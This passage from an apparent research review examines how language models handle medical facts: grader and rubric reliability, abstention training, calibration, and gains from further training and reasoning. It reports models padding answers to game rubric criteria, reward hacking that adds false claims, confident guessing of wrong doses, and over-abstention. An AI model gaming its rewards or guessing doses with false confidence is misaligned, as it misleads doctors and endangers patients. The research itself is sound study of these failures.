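Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the part of each reward model's internal state that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones. The reward models then tended to score plain answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they could not. The method did not work well for sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can push training towards another.

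### How far physicians agree

Physicians should notice more medical errors than crowd workers do, but they often disagree about what makes a good answer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. In each of 29,511 cases, two to five physicians had judged whether an answer met a particular criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time.

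Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the case or on chance. Physicians mostly agreed about very good and very bad answers. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the user's question lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when medical knowledge was uncertain.

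Most of these criteria called for a judgement about conduct, such as whether to send someone to emergency care, so the figures may not apply to doses. Physicians could settle many disagreements about a dose by checking a reference table. Without one, two physicians might agree on an outdated dose.

Expert judgements are expensive as well. Wen and colleagues paid their non-specialist readers $1.50 for a wrong judgement and $3 for a right one, so 100,000 judgements would cost at most $300,000. If a physician cost $150 an hour and took five minutes over each comparison, the same number would cost $1.25 million, and more if the physician looked up every dose.

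### General models as medical graders

Developers often have a general language model grade medical answers, and its judgements can agree with physicians' about as well as physicians agree with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared the judgements of Google's Gemma-4-31B with those of individual HealthBench physicians. Agreement was 0.698 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.672 among the physicians themselves. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians labelled the answers and their disagreements were settled to produce final labels. The best automatic grader scored 0.851 against those final labels, and the two physicians' original labels scored 0.858 and 0.898.

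High average agreement can hide gaps in a grader's knowledge. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that strong graders came close to the agreement of individual physicians, but were biased and seldom declined to judge. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) added a criterion against fabricated evidence, and the grader often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. A model trained on such rewards would learn to avoid correct, up-to-date evidence.

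A reference answer reduces this problem, because the grader then only has to check whether two answers match. In *CURE-Med* (2026), GPT-4.1 scores medical answers this way during reinforcement learning. *MedUPS* (2026) uses DeepSeek-Chat to compare answers with what actually came next in a medical case. It scores each answer from 0 to 2 for correctness, detail, support from the case and completeness, then combines the scores:

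reward = (3 × correctness + detail + 2 × support + completeness) / 14

An answer with no points for correctness could still earn 8/14, or 0.57, if it did well on everything else. The reference supplies the right answer, but the weights determine how much a wrong one lowers the score.

### Rubrics as rewards

Some developers do not expect preference data to contain much medical knowledge. In *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025) used instruction tuning to strengthen their models' medical knowledge and preference data to shape the "style and tone" of the answers. A rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer, can put more medical content into the reward.

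Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, built their rewards in five steps:

1. Three language models wrote answers to about 52,000 medical questions.
2. Gemini 3 Pro wrote criteria for each question, guided by instructions and examples from experts. Medical professionals corrected batches of 500, and their corrections became new examples. By the end, 96.4% of its output passed expert review.
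3. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer met each criterion, and agreed with experts 93.2% of the time.
4. The researchers trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on these judgements, one criterion at a time.
5. Qwen3-8B, the model they wanted to improve, wrote eight answers to each training question, and the reward model scored them.

The reward combines three kinds of criteria:

reward = min(S₁ + αS₂, 1 + m) − λS₃

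S₁ is the weighted share of the main medical criteria that the answer meets, S₂ counts extras such as empathy, and S₃ counts safety violations. The constants α and m limit how much the extras can add. The penalty λ is at least 1 + m, so a single violation cancels even the highest score possible from the main criteria and extras.

Physicians then graded a separate set of 795 examples and agreed very closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The reward model picked the better answer 86.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5 and 64.3% for Qwen3-8B before training. The paper's abstract reports gains of 22.3% in accuracy and 21.7% in safety for the trained chatbot, but these figures match the reward model's gains in judging answers. The chatbot also outperformed versions trained with other rewards on HealthBench and the researchers' own test.

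Experts guided this process, but general models wrote most of the criteria and did most of the grading. Before experts corrected GPT-4.1's judgements, about 17% of its errors came from misinterpreting specialist medical definitions.

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) also has a model write the criteria, including some that describe faults. Its developers found that the grader often misread these, judging whether the answer was good instead of whether it had the fault. In *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), early versions of the model padded their answers with repetitive text to match more criteria, so the developers added criteria that favour dense information. Farrow and colleagues cite two further systems, OpenRubrics and RubricHub, in which training on rubrics raised HealthBench scores.

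The best argument for rubrics is that a criterion, unlike a preference, can contain a fact the grader doesn't know. If a pharmacist writes the criterion "recommends 500 mg once a day", a grader with no medical knowledge can check whether an answer gives the right dose.

Farrow and colleagues tested a general rubric and two sets of more specific ones on 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers, using three graders of different ability. Results depended heavily on the grader with the general rubric, but less so as the criteria became more specific. For the hardest errors, the most specific rubrics scored the correct answer higher 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Without the criteria that checked particular facts, this fell to 66%, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

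The model doesn't see the criteria during training, so rubrics, like preferences, can't reward a dose that the model never gives. But a criterion such as "reduces the dose for kidney failure" can reward an answer that lowers the dose, even if not to the right amount.

### Errors that the criteria do not cover

A rubric can penalise only the errors its writer anticipated. To find out how many errors rubrics miss, Farrow and colleagues took answers written by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one medical error into each. They used 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

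On all three medical tests the researchers tried, the original and altered answers most often received identical scores. HealthBench's rubrics were only a little better than chance at ranking the original higher (0.60, where 0.5 is chance). They gave it the higher score in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, was close to chance.

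Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the reviewers agreed that such errors mattered. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no real difference to the score. A rubric might give points for recommending the right drug and advising follow-up, and the altered answer would still do both. The researchers planted these errors, so errors that occur naturally may be easier or harder to detect.

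Gaps in a rubric become more serious when a model is trained to score well on it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers became longer during training and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria that require something to be included. A more accurate grader made fewer grading mistakes but could not penalise errors the rubric didn't cover.

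A rubric's total score can also hide serious omissions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that models often scored well on communication and administration while leaving out emergency referrals or warnings about unsafe treatments. It recommends capping the total score when an answer omits a critical safety step. The safety penalty in ProMedical has a similar purpose but covers only the violations its criteria describe.

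### Help for judges who lack the knowledge

Researchers have proposed several ways to help a judge who lacks expertise in the subject. In critique, a second model points out possible errors in an answer. In debate, two models argue for different answers and the judge decides between them. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Critique and debate could help a judge notice a bad calculation or an ignored allergy. They are less promising for a rare dose, because the models may not know it either, and the judge could choose the more persuasive guess.

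Search can supply facts that a grader lacks. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs, each made up of an original answer and a version with a planted error, that the rubric had scored the same. A model split each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each one and decided whether the evidence supported it. It selected the planted error for checking in 88.7% of the pairs and judged it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. Wrong doses were among the errors it caught most often.

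But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct. If many were false alarms, penalizing a model for them would teach it to leave out true statements. Farrow and colleagues suggest searching more reliable medical sources. For doses, these could include the reference tables pharmacists use.

Geng and colleagues instead gave medical reference material to the model that wrote the criteria. This raised the reward model's accuracy on a separate set of medical preferences from 83.6% to 84.3% in the version that judged each criterion separately. In a simpler version that did not see the criteria, accuracy fell slightly, from 81.9% to 81.6%.

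## Why models sound sure when they do not know, and whether they can be trained to abstain

Models guess partly because raters reward a confident tone, but a base model guesses before anyone has rated its answers. It does so because it has learned to write text that resembles its training text, and people who write about a drug's dose usually state one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

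### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a base model makes such errors. The limit applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose the training text contains N statements of this kind, all of them true. Let s be the share of these statements whose fact appears exactly once, and W the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday). Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

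error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The idea behind s, which comes from Alan Turing, is that the facts seen only once in a sample indicate how many facts are missing from it. If 20% of the statements in a large sample are about people who appear only once, about 20% of any further statements would be about people who have not appeared at all. A base model that imitates its training text will give birthdays for those people too, and almost all of those birthdays will be wrong.

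With 100 million statements, s at 20% and δ at zero, the lower limit on the error rate for birthdays is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or about 18%. With a million statements it is only about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no lower limit above zero. If each dose has sixteen possible values, W is 15 and the second term alone removes 13 points, which leaves a limit of about 5% for doses even with 100 million statements. The true error rate could be much higher. If a model guessed evenly among sixteen values on a fifth of the questions, those guesses would make about 19% of all its answers wrong.

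The last term, δ, measures how far the model's output departs from its training text. It compares the share of each made up of statements that the model gives a high probability. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. They call this calibration, but a small δ does not mean that the model's stated confidence is justified. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors and has a large δ. The limit therefore applies to base models, and later training can avoid it by teaching the model to abstain.

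The proof treats the language model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid by the probability the model assigns them. The model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier can't do better than chance on people who weren't in its training data, so the model must also make mistakes when it writes.

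The theory doesn't explain every invented fact. Many documents usually mention a published book or article, so few references should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. An earlier version of the theory, from 2024, did not distinguish true statements from false ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version allows any definition of error but still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, so real error rates may be higher.

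### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after later training because developers compare them on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten influential tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that is right with probability p earns p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining.

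If a wrong answer loses L points, the average gain becomes p − L(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | Average score for guessing one dose among sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.06 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.88 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.75 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.38 |

Even a penalty of one-fifteenth of a point for a wrong answer would remove the advantage of guessing among sixteen doses. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it.

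Their follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers first asked the questions without instructions, then again with a note that only right answers would count.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instructions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
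| GPT-5-mini, no instructions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini is less accurate than o4-mini when models can decline to answer, but not when both have to guess, so the two seem to know about the same amount. By declining most questions, GPT-5-mini avoided wrong answers on 56% of the test and gave up right answers on about 6%.

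The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from about 30% to 20% and right answers from 37% to 34%. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 showed the same pattern. A developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four.

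When the question included the scoring rules, the models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough. With stakes equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a model that never answered would have scored higher. Better instructions alone will therefore not solve the problem.

These experiments show that common tests reward guessing, but they don't show how much of the guessing the tests have caused. Nobody retrained a model under different scoring rules, and preference training also favours confident answers. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. A doctor asking for a dose, for example, will not specify penalties for wrong answers.

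### The danger of a familiar name

In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, either answers a question or declines. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default whenever a user asked something, and features for familiar people and topics suppressed them. Michael Jordan's name triggered this suppression, so the model could say which sport he plays, but an obscure name did not, and the model declined. When the researchers activated the familiarity features for the obscure name, the model named an apparently random sport.

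This process can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated some of the familiarity features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

If the same process applies to medicine, a drug or disease that is only partly familiar to the model is more dangerous than one absent from its training data. Cefepime is a common antibiotic, so its name could suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even if the model has not learned the dose for a two-year-old on continuous dialysis, while an invented drug name might not. The researchers did not test doses, and their account is incomplete even for the cases they studied. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not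 make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the other interventions had to be very strong to have an effect.

### What alignment training does to calibration

To abstain well, a model needs some measure of its own uncertainty. The probabilities that a base model gives to its answers are often a good measure. In 2023, OpenAI published calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but after reinforcement learning they matched much less closely.

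One cause is the change in training objective. Next-token training penalises a model for putting too much or too little probability on an answer, whereas reward training favours whichever answer scores best. Suppose that on one kind of question the base model gives its preferred answer a probability of 60%, and is right 60% of the time. If the reward for each of two possible answers equals its chance of being right, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. Under the formula for ideal preference training, with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e², or about 7.4. This raises its probability to 92%, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

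For a question where the base model starts at 90%, the same calculation gives more than 99.99%. The model is overconfident on both kinds of question, but it still gives a higher probability on the kind it gets right more often. Alignment training can therefore distort the probabilities while preserving much of the information in them.

Developers can also reward confidence directly. Suppose a model states a confidence q, and the reward falls by (1 − q)² if the answer is right and by q² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average loss is

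p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q equals p. Overstating and understating both cost the model points. This rule isn't sufficient on its own, because a model that always gave wrong answers with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Adding one point for each right answer solves this. The average reward for an honest model is then p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

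### Stated confidence in medicine

In medicine, the confidence a model states differs widely from the confidence its probabilities show. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose an answer letter and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter.

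The models' typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, even for those that got over 40% of the questions wrong. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.5 (chance) to 0.7. The probability each model assigned to its answer letter separated them better for every model, with scores between 0.71 and 0.87.

GPT-4o had the best results, with 89% of its answers right. The researchers chose the probability threshold that best separated its right and wrong answers. Above the threshold, 98% of answers were right, compared with 66% below it. If GPT-4o declined to answer whenever it fell below the threshold, it would decline about 28 of every 100 questions. It would avoid nine or ten of its 11 errors but withhold about 19 right answers. A doctor might accept that if a second check is quick. The researchers chose the threshold using the same questions they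 tested it on, so it would probably work slightly less well on new ones.

All nine models are now old. A multiple-choice letter is also an unusually easy case because it is a single token, while a dose may take several tokens and the model can word it in many ways. Bentegeac and colleagues expect reasoning models to be harder to assess because their answers depend on many steps. Small models did worse on questions from mainland China, where the probability's score was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini. Still, the study shows that aligned models can have a useful signal of doubt that is almost absent from the confidence they state.

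### Training a model to decline

To teach a model to say "I don't know", developers first have to find questions that it can't answer. These differ from one model to another, so a common method is to let the model try each question several times and count its successes. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that use search. It uses a version of the model that never abstains to estimate the chance p of answering each training question correctly, then sets the basic reward for declining at 1 − p. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, declining has the higher expected reward whenever p is below one half.

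Other developers give a fixed reward for declining to answer. If that reward is r, on the same scale, the model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination across several models and datasets. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also uses a fixed reward, but lets the model stop partway through its reasoning.

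Instruction tuning can also teach a model to abstain. According to earlier research that Dang and colleagues describe, a model answers unfamiliar questions the way it was tuned to answer other questions that were unfamiliar to it. A model tuned to state doses it did not know will tend to invent doses, while one tuned to answer such questions with "I don't know" should tend to decline. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that "I don't know" answers prevented the loss of accuracy that training on unknown facts otherwise caused.

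Training a model to abstain works better for some kinds of questions than for others. *TIAR* (2026) reports scores for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained with R-Tuning, an earlier method that teaches models to say "I don't know". The model scored 91.7 out of 100 on questions with no known answer but only 56.0 on questions with a false premise. These scores combine how often the model abstained when it should have with how often its abstentions were justified. TIAR's own method, which adjusts the reward for abstaining according to the model's attempts during training, narrowed the same model's gap with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

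"I don't know" alone is of limited use to a doctor. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to decline first and then ask a question or name the missing information. For the dialysis patient, the model could decline to give a dose until the doctor supplies the flow rate. This approach helps most when the question lacks a detail. If the model doesn't know the right dose, it can only suggest where to look.

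All these methods risk teaching the model to decline too often. If declining is the safer choice early in training, the model may stop attempting questions altogether. *To Answer or to Abstain* therefore lowers the reward for declining when the model declines too often and raises it when the model declines too rarely.

If abstention training counts a question as unknown because the model failed it, the model may learn to withhold answers that more reasoning would have recovered. Even the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed to recall many facts they had stored. Abstention training could also interfere with training that improves recall. Yang and colleagues' models learned most from trivia questions they almost never got right. A model that had learned to decline such questions would lose those rare successes, so it may be better to train recall first and abstention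 afterwards.

### Whether reasoning training makes abstention worse

Reinforcement learning with checked answers usually rewards only right answers, which should encourage guessing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *AbstentionBench*, which tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing details, false premises and outdated answers. For example, someone may ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

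On questions they should have declined to answer, two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the versions without it. They often invented details missing from the question, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Allowing more reasoning usually made abstention worse, and larger models were hardly better at it than smaller ones. Abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

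Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with checked answers together made the model abstain more often when it should, except when the question lacked context. But the reinforcement learning, which came last, reduced abstention. A language model labeled each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences may not be reliable.

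Most of these questions have no good answer, which is different from having an answer the model does not know. On SimpleQA, where every question has an answer, reasoning had the opposite effect in 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, two early reasoning models, left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggests that the reasoning models may have used their reasoning to recognise what they did not know.

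*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models registered internally that a problem was unsolvable but did not indicate this in their answers. Models may therefore already have the ability to abstain but not be rewarded for using it. The SimpleQA results support this explanation, since GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models, yet GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions and o4-mini hardly any. Reasoning doesn't seem to prevent abstention, and what developers reward probably matters more.

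### Admitting a gap or filling it

It is easier to train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a dose than to teach it the dose through rewards. Models can already produce this common phrase, so it will appear among their attempts and earn rewards. The same phrase also works for thousands of missing facts, while each irregular dose must be learned separately. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, rewards did not raise small models' accuracy on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini, however, gave about a quarter as many wrong answers as o4-mini, although the two had almost the same knowledge.

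To abstain, a model still needs some sign that it may be wrong. It may assign a very high probability to an outdated dose that appears in thousands of documents, and a familiar drug name may make it less uncertain than an unfamiliar one would. In Bentegeac and colleagues' study, 13% of GPT-4o's errors had a probability above the best threshold. Even GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, was wrong on 57% of those it did answer.

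## What has raised medical accuracy: further training, longer reasoning and retrieval

If a model lacks the correct dose and declines to give one, the doctor still doesn't have it. To get more right answers, developers have trained models on medical questions and more medical text, let them reason for longer, and connected them to search. All of these can raise scores on medical tests. But a model can also score higher by making better use of information it already had, so it helps to check what new information, if any, each method adds.

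### Training on medical questions

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) checked the facts in a model's reasoning separately from its final answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on about 40,000 medical problems in two ways. In instruction tuning, the model learned from worked solutions produced by another model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and a checker rewarded it when the final answer matched the reference.

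GPT-4o then split the trained models' answers into steps, picked out the medical fact in each step, looked it up in textbooks and judged whether the two agreed. The fact score is the share of steps that agreed. Averaged over five medical tests, it was 49.7% for the base model, 60.2% after reinforcement learning, 63.4% after instruction tuning and 64.2% after both. (Elsewhere the paper gives the gain from reinforcement learning as 12.4 points instead of 10.5.)

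A model can raise this score without learning any new facts. If an answer has ten steps and five are correct, leaving out three of the wrong ones raises the score from 50% to 71%. The researchers think that reinforcement learning worked in this way, but their direct evidence is one example about a patient who lost hearing after chemotherapy. The instruction-tuned model answered carboplatin and described its mechanism incorrectly. After reinforcement learning, the model gave the right answer, cisplatin, and avoided the mistake. One example can't show whether the instruction-tuned model already contained the correct facts.

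The average scores are stronger evidence that the model gained something besides facts. Adding reinforcement learning after instruction tuning raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 60.0%, while the average fact score rose by less than one point. On PubMedQA, accuracy rose by seven points while the fact score fell by almost five.

The researchers also measured how much each step of reasoning helped. They used a second model to calculate the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model finds that answer more likely, and averaged the fall in perplexity over the steps. Instruction tuning reduced this average from 0.39 to 0.22, which they interpret as damage to reasoning. But the falls from one step to the next add up to the total fall, so the measure is simply

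(perplexity before the first step − perplexity after the last step) / number of steps

A model that takes twice as many steps to reach the same certainty gets half the score. The instruction-tuned model wrote more redundant steps, so part of the decline comes from its longer answers.

In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), Thapa, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to separate test questions that mainly need recall from those that need several steps of reasoning. It agreed with a medical expert on 81% of a sample of 100 questions. Across 11 medical test sets, it classified only 32.8% of questions as needing several steps of reasoning.

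| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, % correct | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 48.4 | 36.0 |
| Prompted to reason step by step | 56.9 | 40.7 |
| Tuned on about 23,000 questions with answers only | 52.5 | 38.3 |
| Tuned on the same questions with worked reasoning | 60.5 | 47.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on hard reasoning questions | 63.6 | 49.0 |

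The step-by-step prompt contains no medical information, yet it added 8.5 points on the knowledge questions. Comparing the tuned model only with direct answers would credit training with the whole 12.1-point gain, although the prompt alone accounts for most of it. Some of the remaining 3.6 points could come from new facts, because the worked reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

The reinforcement learning results also suggest that the model was not mainly learning facts from the training questions. Thapa and colleagues trained the model separately on three sets of 7,627 hard questions: reasoning questions, knowledge questions and a random mixture. Accuracy on knowledge questions reached 63.6% with the reasoning set and 62.7% with the knowledge set. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign of the advantage that learning facts from the knowledge set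 should have produced.

Training can also teach a model to recover from a wrong first answer, which requires no additional medical knowledge. A model tuned on worked reasoning had an overall accuracy of 56.1%, which fell to 45.3% when the researchers started its response with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt. They then added similar false starts to about a quarter of the training examples, each followed by reasoning that reached the right answer. The same test then lowered accuracy only from 56.6% to 53.8%.

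Published scores for medical models can also be too high when test questions appear in the training data. Thapa and colleagues found this overlap in several public training sets, so they removed the known cases and retrained the models.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning for longer gives a model no new information. In *m1* (2025), Huang, Wu and colleagues tested how far it can still raise medical accuracy. From 196,000 medical questions, they kept those that two Qwen models both got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote out its reasoning for these, and the researchers kept the roughly 23,000 solutions that reached the right answer. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on these solutions and varied how many tokens the models could use for reasoning.

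Accuracy rose with the limit up to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell. Averaged over the medical tests, the scores were:

| Model | Step-by-step prompt, no tuning | Tuned on 1,000 examples | Tuned on 23,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 53.4% | 57.8% | 60.3% |
| 32 billion parameters | 61.0% | 68.2% | not tested |

The larger model gained seven points from only 1,000 examples, too few to have stated many of the facts in the tests, so most of the gain probably came from better use of facts it had already stored. With the same 1,000 examples, the larger model scored ten points higher than the smaller one. Training the smaller model on 23 times as many examples raised its score by less than three points. Larger models both store more facts and reason better, and this comparison can't show how much each contributes.

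Huang and colleagues also forced the models to reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" where the reasoning would have ended. This often helps in mathematics, where a second look can expose a faulty step, but it made little difference to the medical scores. In one case, a model correctly named the artery that stops a fused kidney from rising to its normal position. When forced to reconsider, it recalled the anatomy incorrectly and changed to a wrong answer.

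Another question depended on knowing that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, belongs to the internal carotid system. The small model tuned on 1,000 examples wrote the longest reasoning but never stated this fact. The small model tuned on 23,000 examples and the large model both answered correctly after much shorter reasoning. Huang and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge limits what longer reasoning can do.

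These cases alone can't show whether the small model lacked the fact or failed to recall it. But the overall pattern is an early rise followed by a plateau, which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning recovers many stored facts but few missing ones.

Skill at reasoning in other fields did not make up for missing medical knowledge either. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* included a version of Qwen already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, mostly about mathematics and programming. After both models received the same medical instruction tuning, this version scored 38.1%, compared with 52.8% for the ordinary base model, and its fact score was seven points lower.

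### More medical text

Continued pretraining can teach a model a great deal of new information, because the model learns by predicting the next word in articles, guidelines or medical web pages, but early results were disappointing. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025), Jeong, Mani and colleagues compared ten medical models with the general models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and tested whether each difference was larger than chance would explain.

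On questions about medical knowledge, without worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9% of comparisons, lost 35% and tied the rest. Some of the losses were due to the form of the answers. When the researchers forced each model to choose an answer letter, the medical models won 17% of comparisons and lost 15%. Meditron-70B went from no wins to winning 31% of its comparisons. The smaller Meditron had a similar difficulty with the form of its answers in Hariprasad's tests, where many of its replies were unusable.

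Even when the models were forced to answer with a letter, over two-thirds of comparisons between medical and general models were ties. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models may already have been trained on much of the same medical text, including the research articles used to train the medical versions. When they tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for the tests, the medical versions scored only 1.6 points higher on average on medical knowledge, and no higher on questions about clinical notes.

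The Chinese company Baichuan instead trained a new model from scratch. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) explains that the company's developers had struggled to improve a finished model's medical ability without harming its general ability, especially if its original training had ended with a phase of very small adjustments. They trained the new model on 20 trillion tokens and raised the share of medical text as training progressed. Medical experts helped to collect more than a trillion tokens from over 200 kinds of authoritative source.

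Baichuan's 14-billion-parameter model averaged 72.2% on the company's set of medical tests. Qwen2.5 scored 65.4% at the same size and 70.5% at 72 billion parameters, while GPT-4o scored 75.0%. Baichuan's model far outscored the Qwen model of the same size on some rare-disease tests, including one by 81.8% to 66.4%. Its largest lead, 56.0% to 31.4%, was on medical calculations, which depend on skill as well as facts. It scored slightly lower than the same Qwen model on virology.

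The developer ran these tests itself, and the two models differ in design, general training text and alignment training. Measuring what the medical text added would require training the same model again without it. Still, the result makes it plausible that medical text helps more when a model learns from it throughout pretraining. In small-scale experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that mixing questions into the original training worked far better than adding them later.

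Continued pretraining has also produced clearer gains in areas where general models have probably seen less text. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, collected 5.1 billion words of German medical text from the web and trained three instruction-tuned models on it. Average accuracy on four German medical tests rose by 6.6 points for Mistral-7B and 5.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 1.6 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, which is within the margin of error. The larger model probably had less to learn. Some of the smaller models' gains may also reflect improved German rather than added medical knowledge.

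The extra training weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. To restore it, the researchers merged each model's parameters with those of its original version. The merged models kept their higher test scores, and the 24-billion-parameter model's total gain rose to 3.0 points. They also tended to write longer answers and sometimes mixed languages.

#### Medical language comes before medical facts

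The same team then followed eight Qwen models through this kind of training, testing each at 18 points. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), they compared accuracy on exam questions with the preferences of GPT-5-mini, which judged the models' free-text answers against those of the original models. They fitted each set of scores with a curve that rises towards a ceiling:

score after t tokens = starting score + G × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

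G is the total gain and τ sets the speed, so the curve reaches 90% of the gain at t = τ × ln 10, or about 2.3τ. Preference scores reached that point after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and exam accuracy after 3.5 billion. The difference is suggestive (p = 0.06), since only six models had usable curves for both measures.

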